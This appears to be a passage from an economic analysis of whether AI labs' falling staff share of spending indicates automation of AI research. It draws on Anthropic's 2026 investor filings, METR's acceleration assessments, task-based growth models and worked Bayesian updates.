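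| Cause | Headcount | Pay per person | Internal inference | Experiment compute | Algorithmic progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheaper compute, σ above 1 | Grows more slowly than compute | Little change | Grows about as fast as other compute | Many more experiments | Faster |
| Larger frontier experiments | Grows as before | Little change | Little change | More compute, but no more near-frontier experiments | No faster |
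| Abundant capital | Grows as before | Rises | Little change | Spending grows faster than use | Slightly faster |
| Slow hiring | Below plan, with many vacancies | Rises, especially for new hires | May grow to fill the gaps | Grows as planned | Slower than planned |
| Lower stock pay | No change | Falls in the accounts, but cash pay is steady | No change | No change | No change |
| Extra help from agents, recorded as compute | Grows as before | Little change | Grows fast | Little change | Slightly faster |
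| Automation | Grows more slowly or falls, with few vacancies | Rises for scarce skills, falls for work agents can do | Grows fast | Grows if agents produce more ideas to test | Faster if agents are cheaper or better than staff |

If research has constant returns to scale, a bigger budget doesn't change the cheapest mix of staff and compute. Extra capital then lowers the staff share only if the lab spends it on a different mix, for instance by reserving chips before it has research to run on them. Idle chips would be a sign of this.

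Automation and extra help from agents both increase internal inference, but only automation means that people stop doing a task. Staff keep all their old tasks if agents write tests that nobody would have written otherwise. When agents write the tests that engineers used to write, the lab has automated that work, even if it keeps the engineers and gives them other tasks.

Slow hiring is also easy to confuse with automation. In both cases headcount grows slowly while pay rises, and a lab that can't fill its vacancies may use agents instead. Job openings help distinguish them, since a lab that no longer needs as many people should stop advertising for them.

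A staff share usually falls for several reasons at once, and the biggest may have nothing to do with research. Anthropic's staff share in the third quarter of 2026 would have been 26% instead of 15% without the short-term compute it bought largely to meet customer demand. The share was also 26% in the first half of the year, although that period may have included some short-term compute too. An analyst who looked only at the share could easily have mistaken rapid sales growth for automation.

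### How automation can leave the share unchanged

Labour can keep a large share of income even when machines take over most tasks. In *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, Aghion, Jones and Jones (2019) build a model of AI in which capital's share of income stays constant and well below 100%, even with near-complete automation. The model relies on the economist William Baumol's idea that growth may depend more on what is essential and hard to improve than on what we do well.

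When tasks are complements, a task that machines do very cheaply takes up little of the budget, however much of it gets done, and a growing share goes to tasks that only people can do. Automating more tasks raises machines' share of spending, but the falling price of each automated task offsets this. IESE Business School notes that labour's share has remained substantial even in highly automated sectors such as farming and manufacturing.

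The formula gives the fall in the relative price of machine work needed to keep labour's share steady as machines take over tasks. Suppose again that people do half the tasks and labour's share is 50%, and let σ be 0.5. If machines come to do 75% of the tasks, the share stays at 50% if machine work becomes nine times cheaper relative to human work. If they do 90%, it must become 81 times cheaper, and if they do 99%, about 9,800 times. The price must fall further when tasks are easier to substitute for one another. At the σ of 0.61 in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, machine work must become about 17 times cheaper to keep the share steady when machines do 75% of the tasks. If σ is 1, no price change can keep the share steady, because labour's share then equals the share of tasks people do.

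Higher pay can account for part of the change in relative prices. In the first case, agents could become three times cheaper while the pay of the remaining staff triples. This is plausible if few people can do the work that is left, such as deciding which research directions deserve a large training run. If many people could learn it, pay would rise less and the lab would hire more of them. The staff share could stay steady either way, so a steady share doesn't show that people still do most of the research.

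Aghion, Jones and Jones find that when AI automates the production of ideas, tasks that are hard to improve can still prevent explosive growth. If the staff share held steady at a high level in a highly automated lab, it could therefore be because the tasks left to people were limiting the pace of research.

A lab's staff share may also lag behind changes in its models' abilities. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish automation from automatability, where automatability means that AI could match human researchers' improvements at equal cost. A lab might keep its researchers after reaching that point because of regulation or because reorganising takes time.

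### An illustrative update

Bayes' rule shows how much a falling share should change someone's mind. Suppose we think there is a 30% chance that a lab has automated a substantial part of its research. We expect the staff share to fall with a probability of 90% if it has and 80% if it has not, since so many other things lower the share. After seeing a fall, the probability of automation is

0.3 × 0.9 / (0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.8) = 0.325

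or about 32.5%. The observation has barely changed our view.

A staff share that did not fall would be more informative than one that did. That outcome has a 10% chance with automation and a 20% chance without it, so it would lower the probability of automation from 30% to about 18%. But this conclusion assumes that a fall is 90% likely with automation. Someone who takes the Baumol argument seriously might put that figure at only 70%, in which case a fall would lower the probability of automation from 30% to 27%.

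Several observations together can be much stronger evidence than one alone. Each row of the next table adds an observation to those above it and gives the probabilities of seeing all of them together. These probabilities are invented, but they follow the pattern of the seven causes.

| What we observe | Chance with automation | Chance without | Probability of automation, starting from 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
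| Staff share falls | 90% | 80% | 32.5% |
| Internal inference also takes a fast-growing share of R&D compute | 80% | 40% | 46% |
| Hiring also slows, with few vacancies | 40% | 5% | 77% |
| Algorithmic progress also speeds up more than experiment compute can explain | 30% | 1% | 93% |

Joint probabilities matter because the observations are related. A lab that suddenly has more money might increase its internal inference and speed up its research at the same time, so treating these as independent signs of automation would count the same cause twice.

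The staff share adds little to this combination. If, given the other three facts, a fall in the share is 90% likely with automation and 80% likely without it, then leaving the share out of the last row lowers the probability of automation only from 93% to 92%. Most of the evidence comes from figures that labs rarely publish.

However, slower hiring is too strict a test of automation at a fast-growing lab. The table lists only a 40% chance of slower hiring with automation, because a lab whose agents make each researcher more productive may want more researchers. Anthropic's headcount seems to have kept growing quickly while its use of agents increased.

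### Anthropic's claim of AI-driven acceleration

Anthropic has made a direct claim about automation in its stock-market filings. The claim refers to the threshold for automated research in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks. Anthropic would meet the threshold if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, defined as within a factor of five, or if AI progress accelerated dramatically for reasons that probably involve automation.

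Dramatic acceleration means that Anthropic observes or expects capability gains at twice the rate it would expect without significant help from AI. That rate must also be double the fastest that Anthropic has sustained without such help over at least three model generations. Automation must plausibly explain a substantial part of the doubling, as opposed to more staff, more compute or a general rise in productivity. The trend must also seem likely to lead to greater acceleration.

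In the policy's example, compute and algorithmic efficiency each grow threefold a year, so "effective" compute grows ninefold. Doubling the pace would mean making two years' progress in one, an 81-fold gain. If compute still grew only threefold, algorithmic efficiency would have to improve 27-fold, which used to take three years. Doubling overall progress through software alone therefore means roughly tripling the pace of algorithmic progress.

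On 2 November 2026, Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" its definition of "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI", as Rijo reports. Eight days later it filed another amendment. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that in this filing Anthropic said it had determined that it met the threshold, based on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress. The day before, Anthropic had published an assessment of Claude Mythos 5.2, which concluded with some uncertainty that this model did not meet the threshold. The filing and the assessment are compatible because the policy allows Anthropic to count acceleration it expects but has not yet observed.

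This claim is much more specific than a falling staff share could support, since it concerns both the pace of progress and its cause. But outsiders can't check the forecast behind it. Zinner notes that the filing doesn't specify which future models Anthropic means, how much acceleration it expects from them, or when.

The best outside check so far is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Over 11 weeks, METR examined internal performance data, training compute, staffing figures and employee surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees. It concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, quote METR as finding that benchmarks improved as much in the past year as in the previous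 two years. METR was confident that growth in training compute did not explain the change.

The estimate is sensitive to how METR analysed the benchmarks. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, gives a range of 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace, and 1.4 times if the analysis includes other labs' models. METR tentatively guesses that AI assistance accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, and that other factors were probably more important in late 2025. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so readers have to trust METR's judgement on much of this.

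METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) also finds it plausible that Anthropic's mid-July models had already crossed the threshold. Anthropic's August report had put the acceleration at less than a factor of two. According to Zinner, METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from the private version of that report, although most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking the models had not crossed the threshold by then.

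Faster progress, like a falling staff share, can have causes other than automation. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four public measures of capability and attributed it to reasoning models, a new kind of model that people could have developed without help from agents.

More experiment compute is another possible cause. Tadepalli (2026) argues in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* that if AI makes researchers more productive, the lab has a strong reason to buy more compute to test their ideas. In Tadepalli's model, software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × (R&D compute)^0.45. Quadrupling labour alone makes progress 2.1 times faster, while quadrupling both labour and compute makes it four times faster. Accounting for the extra compute reduces AI's share of Anthropic's acceleration from METR's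 figure of 80% to less than half.

The disagreement is partly about what counts as a cause, because the lab might not have bought the compute without the AI assistance. It still matters for policy, because Tadepalli concludes that the result favours regulations that restrict R&D compute.

Tadepalli's account also shows that real automation could lower the staff share or leave it unchanged. Suppose a lab spends 25 on staff and 75 on R&D compute. Agents then quadruple its research labour at negligible cost, and the lab responds by quadrupling its spending on R&D compute. If pay stays the same, the staff share falls from 25% to 8%. If researchers' work becomes so much more valuable that competition for them quadruples their pay too, the share stays at 25%.

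Employee surveys are also direct evidence, but they can easily overstate the effect of AI. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd doubts the fourfold productivity gain that Anthropic's staff reported from Claude Mythos Preview, because METR had found that software engineers greatly overestimated how much AI sped up their work. Staff had reported a median twofold gain from the earlier Claude Opus 4.6. In another internal survey, one of 18 researchers thought Mythos Preview could already replace an entry-level researcher or engineer.

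### What spending shares still add

Spending shares can help us infer what an observed acceleration implies about research labour. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates that doubling overall progress would require algorithms to improve two to three times as fast. Assuming that labour and experiment compute matter equally, Cotra squares this algorithmic speedup to get a four- to ninefold rise in effective labour. Ideas also get harder to find as progress speeds up, so Cotra puts the current figure at perhaps tenfold.

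A lab's accounts can help to test the assumption of equal weights. If the labour elasticity were 0.25 instead of 0.5, the same two- to threefold acceleration in algorithms would need 16 to 81 times as much labour. Anthropic staff informally report a 12-fold gain from internal models, according to Cotra. If ideas did not get harder to find, that gain would produce a two- to threefold acceleration with a labour elasticity between 0.28 and 0.44. That range is roughly consistent with Anthropic's staff share of 26% to 34% in the first half of 2026, but the self-reports are too unreliable to confirm either figure.

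Accounts are also harder to manipulate than most other evidence. A researcher can easily exaggerate a productivity gain in a survey, and a lab can choose which benchmark results to publish. To make research look more automated in its accounts, a lab would have to spend more on chips, cut pay, or misstate its costs to investors and auditors. It has some freedom in classifying costs, and quarterly figures like Anthropic's are unaudited, so annual accounts are the better source.

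Spending records can cover many years in the same units, since a dollar of salary means much the same in 2026 as in 2020 after adjusting for inflation. Benchmarks stop being useful once models solve most of their tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the capabilities most relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure. Changes in stock pay or company structure can still break a spending series, as they did in DeepMind's accounts, but the notes to the accounts often show when this happens.

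The accounts would be much more useful alongside direct measures of AI's role. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes three: how much of AI R&D is done by AI, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the lab allocates its compute. It gives a snapshot of Anthropic's own figures and describes plans to let independent evaluators monitor them. If labs reported the first and third measures every year, along with payroll, headcount and vacancies for research staff, readers would have most of what they need to tell the seven causes apart.

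Payroll is also a check on the strongest claim about automation, that agents can do all of a lab's research at a competitive cost. If they could, the lab would be wasting money by continuing to hire researchers for the same work. Anthropic's personnel expense was slightly higher in the third quarter of 2026 than its average for the first two quarters. This increase fits the company's judgement that Claude Mythos 5.2 does not seem close to replacing its research staff. It is also compatible with the much faster progress METR found, since people may have become more valuable for the tasks that agents still can't do.
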